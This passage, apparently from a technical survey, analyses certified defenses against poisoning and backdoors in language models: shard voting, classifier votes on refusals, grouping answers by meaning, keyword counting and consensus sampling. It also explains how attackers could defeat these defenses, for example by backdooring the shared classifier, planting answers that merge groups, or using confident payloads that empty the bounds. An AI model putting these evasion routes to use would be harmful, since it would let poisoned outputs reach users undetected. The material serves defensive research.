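Scattered classifier errors mostly reduce the radius. If all 20 models refuse and the classifier misreads two of them, the vote is 18 to 2 and the radius falls from 10 to 8. A consistent error is more serious. A classifier that mistakes polite explanations for compliance could misread most of the answers, in both the reference system and the poisoned one. The certificate would still be true, but it would guarantee the classifier's incorrect yes-or-no label.

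An attacker can also train a model to comply in a way that the classifier labels as a refusal. This gains the attacker no extra votes, because the proof already assumes that each poisoned model can return whichever bit the attacker wants. It does harm if the system releases that answer as a refusal, which the system can avoid by returning a fixed refusal sentence instead of a model's answer.

Half-refusals are harder to handle. An answer might begin "I can't help with that, but people usually start by" and go on to give instructions. A predicate that checks for an apology counts this as a refusal, as a first-token test would, while a stricter one, such as "contains no usable instructions", counts it as compliance. The stricter predicate is safer, but the classifier will make more mistakes with it, and small differences between clean models may flip more bits. The developer could instead use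 three labels, "refuses", "partly complies" and "complies", since the majority-vote theorem allows any number. The developer could also score how far each answer complies and take the median.

### When the classifier's own training data is poisoned

A backdoor in the shared classifier invalidates the proof, because one trigger could flip all 20 bits at once, however few examples the attacker had changed. The trigger has to appear in the text the classifier reads, which is easy to arrange if the classifier reads the user's prompt along with the answer.

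One remedy is to train a separate classifier on each shard and use it only for that shard's model. A changed example then still affects at most one bit, though each classifier has much less training data. The alternative is to certify the classifier itself, and several methods do this for text.

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) splits up the words instead of the examples. A hash function assigns every word to one of, say, seven groups. Each training text becomes seven fragments, one per group, and each fragment keeps the label of the whole text. One classifier trains on each group's fragments. A new text is split the same way, and the seven classifiers vote on its label. A trigger word always falls into the same group, so a one-word trigger can corrupt only one classifier, even if the attacker puts it into thousands of texts. A trigger of *e* words can corrupt at most *e* classifiers.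 Sorting the words within each fragment into a fixed order also removes any trigger that depends on word order.

This makes a big difference when there is a lot of poison. On a toxicity dataset of 5,823 short texts, 1% poison is about 58 texts, so Deep Partition Aggregation would need at least 116 shards of about 50 texts each. With 1% poison and a one-word trigger, its certified accuracy was 12%, while TextGuard's was 62%. With 10% poison, Deep Partition Aggregation fell to 0% and TextGuard to 60%.

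Longer triggers are much harder to withstand. The table below is for seven groups and 10% poison.

| Words in the trigger | TextGuard, certified accuracy | Undefended classifier, accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76% | 97% |
| 1 | 56% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 32% | 0% |
| 3 | 12% | 0% |

Even without a trigger, splitting the words lowers accuracy by about 20 points, which is a large loss for a classifier that every vote depends on. In these tests, the attacker wants harmless texts labelled as toxic. The theorem also covers an attacker who wants to get toxic text past a filter, but the figures don't measure that case.

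If the attacker relabels the poisoned texts, Pei and colleagues' certificate compares the classifier with a reference classifier trained on data that keeps the false labels and lacks only the trigger. Their proof therefore rules out the effect of the trigger but not of the mislabelling. When the poison rose from 10% to 30%, certified accuracy without any trigger fell from 76% to 39%. If the attacker leaves the labels alone, the reference is the classifier trained on clean data.

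The proof also assumes that the attacker only reorders words and inserts words from a small set. A paraphrasing attack that rewrote whole sentences violated this assumption. On the toxicity data, it succeeded 44% of the time against a version of TextGuard tuned for practical use, compared with 98% without a defence.

Other methods deal with a classifier built on a pretrained model that is already poisoned. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, randomise both the model's parameters and the parts of the input text that seem most vulnerable, without needing access to the poisoned pretraining data. They measure changes to the text in insertions, deletions, swaps and similar edits, so the radius limits how many edits the trigger can make, not how many documents can be poisoned. Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024), in *CROWD*, also certify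 language-model classifiers against backdoors by smoothing over the weights.

These certificates could protect the judge in a predicate vote, but they do not apply to the models that write the answers. For example, a model trained on TextGuard's sorted fragments would never learn to write a sentence.

### The four test backdoors

Nonsense is unwanted under any prompt, so a developer can filter it out by measuring each answer's perplexity with a trusted language model and blocking those that score too high. Beyond this, the ensemble only supplies a readable answer from one of the other models.

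Predicate voting is best suited to backdoors that remove refusals, because a classifier can recognise when a response complies, but whether the model should comply depends on the prompt. If the vote on the triggered prompt is 16 to 4 for refusing, a backdoor that used up to six changes to the training data cannot have altered the decision. If the system then replies with a fixed refusal sentence, the attacker controls none of the text.

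A wrong detail usually doesn't change any of an answer's recognisable properties. All 20 answers may be helpful, on topic and written in working code, while the one the system releases contains the attacker's flaw. The property that matters is whether the code is secure, and a classifier that could reliably decide that would work as a filter without any vote. Numbers are a partial exception. If 21 models each recommend a dose, the system can extract the doses and certify a range for the median, which protects the dose but not the instructions around it.

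Slant is also a poor fit for this kind of guarantee. When users ask about coffee shops, a vote on whether the answer mentions Starbucks preserves the decision that clean training would have produced, which a filter couldn't do. But the vote doesn't protect the tone of the mention. In the warmth-score example, an attacker with five changes might raise the median from 52 to 55 on every question about the company. Each answer would be within its certified range, and the system would still favour the company every time.

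## Voting over answers that mean the same

A vote on a single property, such as whether an answer is a refusal, leaves the rest of the content unprotected. To protect the content without requiring identical wording, the ensemble could group answers that mean the same and vote between groups. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would then count as two votes for one answer. However, the majority-vote theorem assumes that an attacker can change at most one vote per changed shard, and most ways of grouping texts let the attacker change more.

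### Grouping texts by meaning

The best-known method comes from research on detecting uncertainty in a model's answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers to a question and measure how much they differ in meaning. They treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. A small language model trained to classify sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction checks both directions. Its input includes the question, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a complete claim without it.

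The procedure takes the answers in order, adding each to a group if it matches the group's first member and starting a new group if it matches none. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%, grouping leaves two meanings with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls from 0.94 to 0.33.

A general-purpose language model can also check whether two answers mean the same. *VISTA* (2026) prompts one to check whether answer A entails answer B, then whether B entails A, and links the two if both replies are yes. Every chain of linked answers becomes one group. Other methods group answers whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, lie close together. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) attaches the question to each answer before computing its embedding, so that short answers keep their context. *HEDGE*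 (2025) tries both entailment and embeddings, and groups chains of linked answers in each case.

### One answer can merge two groups

For one changed shard to move only one vote, each model's vote must depend on that model's own answer alone. Write y₁ … y_S for the answers to prompt x, and ℓᵢ for the label that the program counts for model i. The theorem covers any fixed rule g of the form

ℓᵢ = g(x, yᵢ)

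Grouping uses a rule of a different form:

ℓᵢ = gᵢ(x, y₁, …, y_S)

A single changed answer can therefore change the labels of models that the attacker never reached.

Suppose 20 models answer the question "When does the museum close?" Eight say 5 pm, seven say 6 pm and five say 6:30, and the judge puts these answers in three separate groups. The attacker poisons one of the eight, which now answers "shortly after 6". If the judge accepts this as equivalent to both "6 pm" and "6:30", the new answer merges those two groups, and 5 pm loses by 7 votes to 13.

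A lead of 8 to 7 has a radius of zero, so no certificate fails in that example. But with groups of 10, 5 and 5, the theorem would give a radius of 2. That certificate would be false, because changing one answer in the largest group to one that bridges the two smaller groups makes the result 9 against 11.

Equivalence is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes transitivity as part of the strongest assumption that any family of such methods makes about how answers relate. Entailment models don't satisfy it. In *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) found that these models handled chained inferences inconsistently. Comparing embeddings by distance also fails, and a better model would not fix this, because closeness is not transitive.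 With a distance limit of 1, a point at 0.9 matches points at 0 and 1.8, but those two points are too far apart to match each other.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups can depend on the order of comparison, though they found this rarely mattered in practice. It could matter a lot against an attacker. Their procedure compares each later answer with a group's first member, so "shortly after 6" merges the two groups only if it comes before the other answers in both. An attacker who knows the order can aim a poisoned example at the first shard.

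Chains can also merge groups without any attack. With groups of 8, 7 and 5 answers, there are 131 pairs of answers from different groups. If the judge wrongly matches 1% of such pairs, independently, the chance of at least one false link is about 73%. HEDGE adds a filter that stops answers with opposite meanings from merging, but answers that differ without contradicting each other can still merge.

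### Repairs and what they cost

The cleanest fix is to label each answer without looking at the others. A program could extract the closing time and round it to the nearest half hour, or compare each answer with reference texts written beforehand. The theorem then applies unchanged, even if the labels are sometimes wrong. But any fixed boundary separates some answers that should count as the same (6:14 rounds to 6:00 and 6:16 to 6:30), and a page of advice has no obvious label.

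Comparing every answer with one fixed text also works. *Anchor and Check* (2026) uses a single anchor answer, and points out that a wrong match affects this comparison only if it involves the anchor, whereas in a grouping it can change the size of several groups. For a certificate, the anchor would have to come from outside the ensemble, because if a shard model wrote it, one poisoned example could change the comparison for all 20 models.

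If the developer fixes the possible answers in advance, as in a multiple-choice test, the answers don't need grouping, but the models no longer write freely. Collecting the options from the models' own answers would bring the problem back. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes an uncertainty method that does this by turning groups of free answers into a multiple-choice question. In a certified vote, a poisoned model could add or reword an option and so affect how the clean models choose.

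A stricter definition of a group keeps the text free. Suppose every member has to match every other member, and the largest such group wins. "Shortly after 6" can then join the 6 pm group or the 6:30 group but can't merge them, because "6 pm" and "6:30" don't match. Let n₁ be the size of the winning group and n₂ the size of the largest group that shares no member with it. After r changes, at least n₁ − r members of the old winner remain and still match one another. A group that contains none of them can have at most n₂ + r members. So if

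n₁ − n₂ ≥ 2r + 1

the new winning group must contain at least one unchanged answer from the old one. With groups of 10, 5 and 5, this gives a sound radius of 2.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the other members of the new group need only match that one surviving answer. The group can also lose a vote each time the judge misses a match. Ten equivalent answers form 45 pairs, so a judge that misses 5% of matches will leave about two pairs unlinked.

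*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a related rule for systems that answer from retrieved documents. The language model answers from each document separately, an entailment model marks which pairs of answers contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers are free of contradictions. Searching all subsets of 20 documents takes milliseconds. The system keeps exactly the uncorrupted documents if they are in the majority, they agree with each other, the corrupted documents contradict them, and the entailment model makes no errors.

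Shen and colleagues prove that, even with an imperfect judge, the chance of keeping a corrupted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are corrupt and the judge's errors are rare and independent. In simulations with a 5% rate of false contradictions, the chance stayed near zero until about three of 10 documents, or seven of 20, were corrupt. The assumption of independence is weak because the same malicious answer goes into every comparison, so if it gets past the judge once, it will probably do so again. The proof also requires a lower rate of false contradictions as documents are added, at most about 3% when 16 are clean.

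The last option is to keep the chained groups and work out the worst that r changed answers could do. This usually gives no useful guarantee, because one changed answer that matched all the others would pull all 20 into a single group containing every meaning. Such an answer is plausible. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that language models judging answers against a reference wrongly accepted empty ones at rates from under 1% to well over half, depending on the model. A worst-case count is useful only if the attacker's options are few enough to list.

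### Counting keywords instead of grouping answers

RobustRAG, the defence by Xiang and colleagues against corrupted documents, makes such a list possible by counting keywords:

1. The language model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer.
3. The program keeps the keywords whose counts reach a threshold.
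4. The language model writes a final answer from those keywords, without seeing any passage.

One corrupted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count. Suppose one of ten passages is corrupt and the threshold is 2. If "Everest" appears in eight of the nine clean answers, "Nepal" in one and "Fuji" in none, then "Everest" stays and "Fuji" cannot reach 2. The attacker can decide only whether "Nepal" stays, so the final answer comes from one of two keyword sets.

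To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues generate an answer for every keyword set the attacker could cause and take the lowest score, τ. Whatever the attacker writes in up to k′ passages, the answer scores at least τ. If more than 15 keywords are in doubt, there are too many sets to try, so they report τ as zero. Computing τ requires clean passages and a reference answer, so researchers can use it to evaluate the defence on a test set, but it doesn't give a user a radius for each new question.

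RobustRAG also has a next-token variant, which adds up the probabilities the model gives each token after reading each passage. The table shows results for Mistral-7B with one of the ten passages corrupted.

| Task | Method | Score without attack | Guaranteed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News questions, multiple choice | Plain vote | 81% | 71% |
| News questions, short answer | Keywords | 71% | 38% |
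| News questions, short answer | Next token | 62% | 37% |
| General questions, short answer | Keywords | 61% | 26% |
| General questions, short answer | Next token | 62% | 29% |
| Biographies, out of 100 | Keywords | 64.8 | 46.6 |

Free text lowers the guaranteed score more than it lowers accuracy without an attack. On news questions, the guaranteed score falls from 71% with fixed options to 38% with keywords, while accuracy without an attack falls by ten points. The guaranteed score is also well below the accuracy measured under known attacks. Against the two that Xiang and colleagues tried, the keyword method still answered 72% of the news questions correctly.

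Keywords lose too much information for longer texts. Shen and colleagues compared the methods on biographies written by Llama-3.2-3B. Without an attack, the keyword method scored 56 and their own method scored 73. With the top-ranked document corrupted, the scores fell to 53 and 71.

Neither defence covers poisoned training data, because both rely on an unpoisoned model to read the documents and write the answer. A developer could adapt keyword counting by collecting one answer from each shard model, but a model trained without any of the attacker's data would have to write the final text. The attacker could also remove keywords from a poisoned model's answer, so counts could fall as well as rise. If the attacker could change the answers of three out of 20 models and the threshold were fixed at 8, keywords with counts of 11 or more would certainly be kept and those with counts of 4 or fewer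 would certainly be dropped. The developer would have to try every combination of the keywords with counts from 5 to 10.

### How reliable equivalence judges are

On ordinary text, judges are right about nine times in ten. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers from each of two question sets by hand and found their entailment test 92.7% accurate on one set and 95.3% on the other. *AutoVerifier* (2026) averages 93% on four benchmarks that compare answers with a reference. In *Peerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with a human on 89.3% of 150 pairs of claims, but on only 84% of the pairs from a model that tended to write long claims. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), language-model judges, entailment models and embeddings matched a human's groupings about equally well.

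The direction of the errors matters more than the total. If a judge is too strict, it splits votes and lowers the radius, so the developer loses useful answers, whereas a lenient judge helps the attacker by counting different answers as the same. The judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) was strict, wrongly rejecting 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepting 0.9%. The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) was wrong on only 4.7% of its verdicts, but its errors leaned towards acceptance. They also clustered by question, which is more evidence against treating errors as independent. *Anchor and Check* audited 200 pairs that an entailment model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

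Tests of whether two answers mean the same are less accurate on harder text. The entailment model that Shen and colleagues used scores about 91% on ordinary sentence pairs but 70% on pairs chosen to be difficult. The accuracy of Kuhn and colleagues' test fell to 61% when a high sampling temperature produced garbled answers. An attacker chooses the text being compared, so these lower figures are more relevant, and even they may be too high.

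Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, rewrote correct answers so that only the key fact changed. A standard embedding model gave the original and rewritten answers an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1, even though they contradicted each other. Entailment models had the opposite problem. Two correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence, scored only 0.29. A lenient threshold on embedding similarity would therefore group a right answer with a wrong one, while an entailment test might separate two right ones.

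### Which text to release

As with a yes-or-no vote, a text released from the winning group may come from a poisoned model. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* picks a representative answer from the densest region of embeddings. This makes sense for accuracy, but an attacker could add a payload to an otherwise typical answer. Universal self-consistency, as *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) describes it, prompts a language model to choose among the answers. This again breaks the one-vote condition, because its input includes the poisoned answers.

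Releasing less text is safer, for example a fixed reply or only a phrase that many answers share. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* counts how many answers contain each shared phrase and uses the counts as votes. If a fixed rule determines which phrases are eligible, each answer adds at most one vote to any phrase, so the ordinary theorem would cover the released phrase. However, overlapping phrases such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest" would compete, often leaving the winner with a small lead.

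### The four test backdoors

Random text shares no meaning with other random text, so nonsense from several poisoned models should split into small groups and lose the vote to any clean answers that agree. This is less certain because judgments of whether two answers mean the same have low accuracy on garbled text, particularly if a single wrong match can merge groups.

When an attack aims to stop a model from refusing, grouping answers by meaning is worse than a yes-or-no vote on whether to refuse. "I can't help with that" doesn't entail "That is illegal and dangerous", so an entailment test could put these two refusals in different groups.

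Two-way entailment helps against some slanted answers. If a poisoned model adds a recommendation of Starbucks, the clean answers don't entail it, so the judge should group the slanted answer separately. The test also separates honest answers that differ in length. It would probably miss a slant that only makes the tone warmer, because that adds no claim.

A wrong detail is the most dangerous case, because the vote can look unanimous. Suppose 19 clean models recommend 2.3 g of a chemical, as in Ghitu and Wicker's example, and one poisoned model recommends 2.2 g. If the judge treats the answers as equivalent, all 20 form one group with the largest possible radius, and the system may release the poisoned text. The certificate would be true, since the reference trained on clean data also gives an answer from that group, but the user could still get the wrong amount. Some judges' instructions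 make this more likely. For example, *VISTA* prompts its judge to ignore differences in level of detail and focus on the core claim.

Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model to separate answers that differ in the fact the user asked for. In 120 of 126 comparisons, using the embedding model made existing methods better at detecting answers that were likely to be wrong. It might catch a wrong dose when the user asks for the dose, but it might miss a wrong temperature elsewhere in the same recipe because the user didn't ask about the temperature.

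The developer could extract every number, unit and chemical formula from each answer and vote on the whole list, which would separate 2.2 g from 2.3 g without a judge. The system would have to release only the list, or a text that a trusted model writes from it, to keep other poisoned text out. Program code has no comparable list, since an exploitable flaw may be a missing check that no extraction rule covers.

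## Bounding output probabilities by agreement among models

Even when the shard models vote unanimously on an answer's meaning, the system can still release a poisoned text. A different kind of guarantee limits the probability that the released text is harmful. Each shard model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the system combines these probabilities, so nobody has to decide which answers count as the same.

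### Picking one model at random

The simplest system picks one of the S shard models at random for each prompt and returns its answer. Let E be any set of answers, such as all those that contain an exploitable flaw. The chance that the system's answer falls in E is the average of the S models' chances. An attacker who makes r insertions and deletions alters at most r models, and each altered model's chance can move by at most 1. So for every prompt x,

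| P(E | x) with poison − P(E | x) without | ≤ r / S

If five of 500 shards are altered, the probability of any behaviour on any prompt changes by at most one percentage point. The bound covers even prompts with triggers nobody has thought of, so a developer can state it before deployment. It holds even if the models disagree, and it holds when training is random, as long as the probabilities are averaged over training runs.

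In exchange, the user gets an answer from a single model trained on a five-hundredth of the data, which can be far less accurate than a vote. The bound is also loose for serious harms, since a 1% chance of recommending a lethal dose is a large increase if clean models would never recommend one.

The risk grows with repeated use. If five of the 500 models carry a backdoor and the system picks one at random for each prompt, a user who sends 100 triggered prompts has a 63% chance of reaching a poisoned model at least once. The developer could assign each user one model permanently, but then 1% of users would always get a poisoned model. If the developer instead used a hash of the prompt to pick the model, an attacker who knew the hash could search for a trigger that leads to a poisoned model, so the hash would need a secret key.

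### The minimum of two models

A bound that multiplies the clean probability instead of adding to it would keep rare harms rare. The best-known bound of this kind comes from research on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) try to stop a model from reproducing a protected work in its training data. They split the data in two and train a model on each half. If the work appears only once, one of the two models is trained without it.

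Write q₁ and q₂ for the two models. The combined model gives each answer the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that they sum to one:

p(y | x) = min{ q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) } / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ over y of min{ q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) }

The number Z(x) is the overlap, the probability that the two output distributions share. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common. The guarantee takes three lines:

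1. The minimum is no larger than either probability, so p(y | x) ≤ qᵢ(y | x) / Z(x) for both models.
2. Adding up over all the answers in a set E gives p(E | x) ≤ qᵢ(E | x) / Z(x).
3. This holds for whichever model never saw the work. With k = log₂(1 / Z(x)), the combined model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as that model to produce anything in E.

Vyas and colleagues call this property k-near access-freeness. If the overlap is one half and the model without access would reproduce the work once in a million answers, the combined model does so at most twice in a million. In their example, each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and the two behave alike the rest of the time, so taking the minimum of their probabilities excludes both texts.

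If a work appears in up to m training examples, they split the data into m + 1 shards, so that at least one shard lacks it, and take the minimum probability over all m + 1 models. The same argument carries over to poisoning, though this is an inference and not a result of theirs. An attacker with a budget of r alters at most r shards, so at least one of r + 1 models is the same as if all the data were clean. *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model* (2024) already applies the method to poisoned data, with a small trusted model as the reference. Without a trusted model, guarding against 250 poisoned documents would take 251 shard models whose output distributions all overlap.

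Memorised items are the closest analogue to a backdoor payload in this literature, and the method suppresses them. Vyas and colleagues added copies of two images to a training set until they made up about 2% of it. They rejected any generated image that was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely under a model trained on everything as under one of the half-data models. This removed 3.5% of the output, and none of 2,000 remaining samples was a copy. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, repeated 600 texts 40 times each and prompted their models with the first ten tokens. Taking the minimum at each token gave continuations much further from the memorised ones.

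Unlike a copyrighted work, however, an attacker can make the overlap shrink to almost nothing. Suppose the trigger makes q₁ put all its probability on the payload, while the clean q₂ gives the payload a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The minimum is then zero everywhere except at the payload. Rescaling turns 10⁻³⁰ into 1, so the combined model returns the payload every time. The theorem still holds, but with an overlap of 10⁻³⁰ it gives no useful bound.

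*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves the copyright version of this. If a training procedure stores each work under a description of its ideas and recites the work when prompted with that description, the combined model recites it with certainty. The same result for a confident backdoor is an inference from this proof. Rescaling the probabilities causes this failure, so a safe system must be able to return nothing.

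### When the bound becomes empty

For language, Vyas and colleagues trained two models of 350 million parameters on separate parts of C4, a collection of web text, and combined them by taking the minimum of their probabilities one token at a time. The average k was 0.228 per token, against an entropy of 3.225. Entropy here is the average negative logarithm of a token's probability. The paper states that its logarithms are in base 2, but the reported losses look like natural logarithms, which are usual for such models. In either base, k is 7% of the entropy, and for models of 125 million parameters it was 13%. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original, with a loss of 3.16 instead of 3.2.

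Seven per cent is a strong result for copyright. The clean model's probability of producing a long passage it has never seen shrinks exponentially with the passage's length, and the bound offsets only about a fourteenth of the exponent. This assumes k stays near its average, which Vyas and colleagues acknowledge will not strictly hold.

A backdoor's payload need not be surprising, though. If clean models mention Starbucks in 1% of answers to some prompt, the surprisal of a mention is 6.6 bits (4.6 nats) regardless of the answer's length, but k grows by 0.228 per token. The bound on the poisoned system's rate of mentions therefore passes 100% after 21 tokens if k is in nats, or 30 if it is in bits.

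Vijayavallabh (2026) proves in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* that a budget of K places no limit on the probability of an event whose surprisal under the clean model is K or less. In a copyright system that counts its budget per token relative to a trusted model, the total budget exceeded the surprisal of each of the 758 protected passages tested. Chen and colleagues found that the measured bound on a fine-tuned GPT-2 also grew roughly in line with the length of the text.

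Some versions of near access-freeness limit the average of the log-ratio instead of its maximum. This gives smaller values (0.058 per token for the larger models) but a weaker guarantee. Vijayavallabh shows that if the limit on the average is half an event's surprisal, the event can still occur about half the time.

### Consensus sampling

Taking the minimum also lets one poisoned model suppress all the good answers by assigning them very low probabilities. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) first consider the median of the models' probabilities, which a minority of models can't raise or lower much. Nobody knows how to sample from that distribution efficiently, but their algorithm gets a similar effect by drawing answers and rejecting most of those that only a few models would be likely to produce.

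The developer chooses g, the number of the S models to treat as clean, and N, the number of attempts.

1. Pick a model at random and have it write a complete answer, y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the S models gives to y.
3. Divide the average of the g smallest probabilities by the average of all S.
4. Return y with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise, discard it and start again.
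5. After N failed attempts, abstain.

Suppose one of three models is poisoned and g = 2. The poisoned model gives its payload probability 1, and the other two give it 10⁻²⁰ each. The two smallest probabilities average 10⁻²⁰ and all three average about one third, so the program almost never accepts the payload (the probability is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰). An ordinary answer might get 0.02 and 0.01 from the clean models and 0 from the poisoned one. The two smallest then average 0.005 and all three average 0.01, so the program accepts the answer half the time.

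In any one attempt, the chance of drawing y and accepting it works out to exactly the average of the g smallest probabilities. That is no more than the average over any g models, including g clean ones. Adding up over a set U of harmful answers and over N attempts gives the risk bound:

P(answer in U) ≤ N × (average probability of U under the g safest models)

Nobody has to know which models are clean or what U contains. The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)ᴺ, where Z is now the sum over all answers of the average of the g smallest probabilities. If more than half the models are clean, it is at most

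(1 − Δ / g)ᴺ

where Δ is the overlap among the best-matched group of S − g + 1 clean models. With three models, two of them clean and overlapping by 0.2, the system abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴺ. More attempts reduce abstention and raise the risk bound in proportion. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method beats this trade-off in the worst case.

They also note that the algorithm suits backdoors better than jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than S − g models, whereas one jailbreak often works on many models at once. They have independently developed models in mind, so applying the theorem to shards is again an inference, but a short one. Since r changes leave at least S − r shard models untouched, the developer sets g = S − r. With 20 shards, a budget of 5 changes and four attempts, a flaw that appears in one in 10,000 of the untouched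 models' answers appears in the output at most four times in 10,000. Under the same attack, picking a model at random guarantees only that the rate rises by no more than 25 percentage points.

The factor of 4 is relative to the 15 untouched models. Relative to a random pick from all 20 clean-trained models, the factor is at most 4 × 20/15, or about 5.3, because the total risk of the 15 untouched models can't exceed that of all 20.

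Kalai and colleagues also say that the system behaves exactly as if the clean models had written N answers and the attacker, through the poisoned models, could influence only which of them, if any, the system releases.

### The image test

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on hidden messages in images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary images with Janus-Pro-7B, while a third used the same model to generate a normal-looking image that encoded a fictitious credit card number. The last column of the table applies their abstention formula to this setup.

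| Method | Images with the hidden number | Abstentions | Abstentions expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice of source | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 1 attempt | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| 2 attempts | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| 3 attempts | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 4 attempts | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The first row shows the random-shard rule with one of three models altered. Its result follows from the test's design, as does the easy success of the other rows, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, while the third source put all its probability on its own image. Seeing no failures in only 30 prompts is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The test confirms that the algorithm works as the theorem predicts when clean models overlap fully, but it doesn't measure how often separately trained models do.

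### Why overlap shrinks with length

Suppose that at each step two clean models agree on 90% of the probability and put the other 10% on tokens to which the other model assigns no probability. Their overlap is 0.9 for the next token, but only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, for a 100-token answer. If these are the clean models in the three-model example and the poisoned one gives their answers no probability, the system needs about 52,000 attempts to answer even half the time. The risk bound is then 52,000 times the clean rate, so it would allow a harm that clean models cause once in a million answers to occur about 5% of the time.

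Real overlap can shrink more slowly. If one model chooses between two words with probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the other has these reversed, their overlap is again 0.9 per token. But the differences partly cancel over a long text, so their overlap on 100-token answers is about 0.3. Kalai and colleagues add that once a model has started with one punctuation convention, it tends to keep it, even if it would have chosen another at the start. They still expect overlap to be exponentially small for long answers from models not designed to overlap. The measurements by Vyas and colleagues are consistent with this, since a k of 0.228 means an overlap of about 0.80 or 0.85 per token.

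The bound also depends on the sampling temperature. Under greedy decoding, each model puts all its probability on a single text, so the overlap of two models is either 1 or 0, which brings back the problem of split votes. Raising the temperature brings the distributions closer together. Chen and colleagues found that this improved the bound, whereas a stricter acceptance threshold did not reliably do so. But a very high temperature makes the distributions so flat that the models produce poor text.

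A developer could run consensus sampling on short blocks, where models overlap more. By the same argument as before, the risk factors for the blocks then multiply together. Ten blocks of ten tokens, with four attempts each, give a combined factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Vijayavallabh also shows, for a similar scheme, that such a guarantee holds only when probabilities are conditioned on the text up to the start of a block. If they are also conditioned on an unlikely opening within the block, no fixed factor applies to the rest of it.

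Kalai and colleagues suggest multiplying the acceptance ratio by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. This weakens the bound by the same factor but avoids running 2ᴸ times as many attempts. They think the worst case may be pessimistic, because an attacker who can't see the clean models will struggle to imitate them. That may be true, but relying on it means replacing the proof with a guess about the attacker.

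Overlap is much higher for short, constrained outputs such as a yes-or-no answer, a chemical formula or the name of a tool. Shard models fine-tuned from one base model should also overlap more, though any poison in the base model reaches all of them.

### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes reliable consensus sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same N attempts. If all of them fail, it keeps the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance, up to g of them. For each of these answers, it adds up the S − g highest probabilities that the models assigned, then returns the answer with the largest sum.

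As printed, the rule for that last step favours a backdoor whose payload some models give a high probability. Suppose five of 20 models are certain of the same payload, g is 15 and N is 4. All four rejected answers remain candidates. The payload's five highest probabilities sum to about 5, while an ordinary long answer's sum is tiny, so the payload is selected whenever at least one of the four attempts drew it, which happens 68% of the time.

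The paper's risk bound includes an extra term for this step, equal to the chance of reaching it times the chance that it returns something harmful. The paper calls this term negligible on the grounds that (1 − Z)ᴺ shrinks quickly as attempts increase. However, it shrinks slowly for long answers, because the overlap Z is tiny.

In simulations, 77.4% of the new method's responses came from safe models, compared with 12.6% for ordinary consensus sampling, which abstained 75.8% of the time. When the unsafe models colluded, the figures were 67.9% and 1.5%. These numbers appear to count an abstention as a failure to return a safe response. If so, without collusion, the new method returned an answer from an unsafe model about 23% of the time, nearly twice as often as ordinary consensus sampling, at about 12%. The simulations used perturbed copies of the safe models' distributions as the unsafe models,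 not models with real backdoors.

### Many answers

All these guarantees apply to one response, and how they weaken over many responses depends on the kind of harm. If a single bad response is enough to do the damage, the total risk is at most the sum of the risks of each response. With four attempts per prompt and a clean risk of one in a billion, the total risk over 1,000 prompts is at most four in a million. Picking at random from 500 shards, five of them poisoned, would almost certainly fail at least once over the same 1,000 prompts.

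If the harm builds up across responses, the factors multiply. Cohen proves that a model can be near access-free for an arbitrarily small k and still let a user rebuild the entire training set. In the proof, the clean model answers every prompt with 0 or 1, with equal probability. The other model answers prompt j with the jth bit of the training data slightly more than half the time, or 53.6% of the time when k is 0.1. A user who repeats each prompt many times and takes the more common answer recovers every bit.

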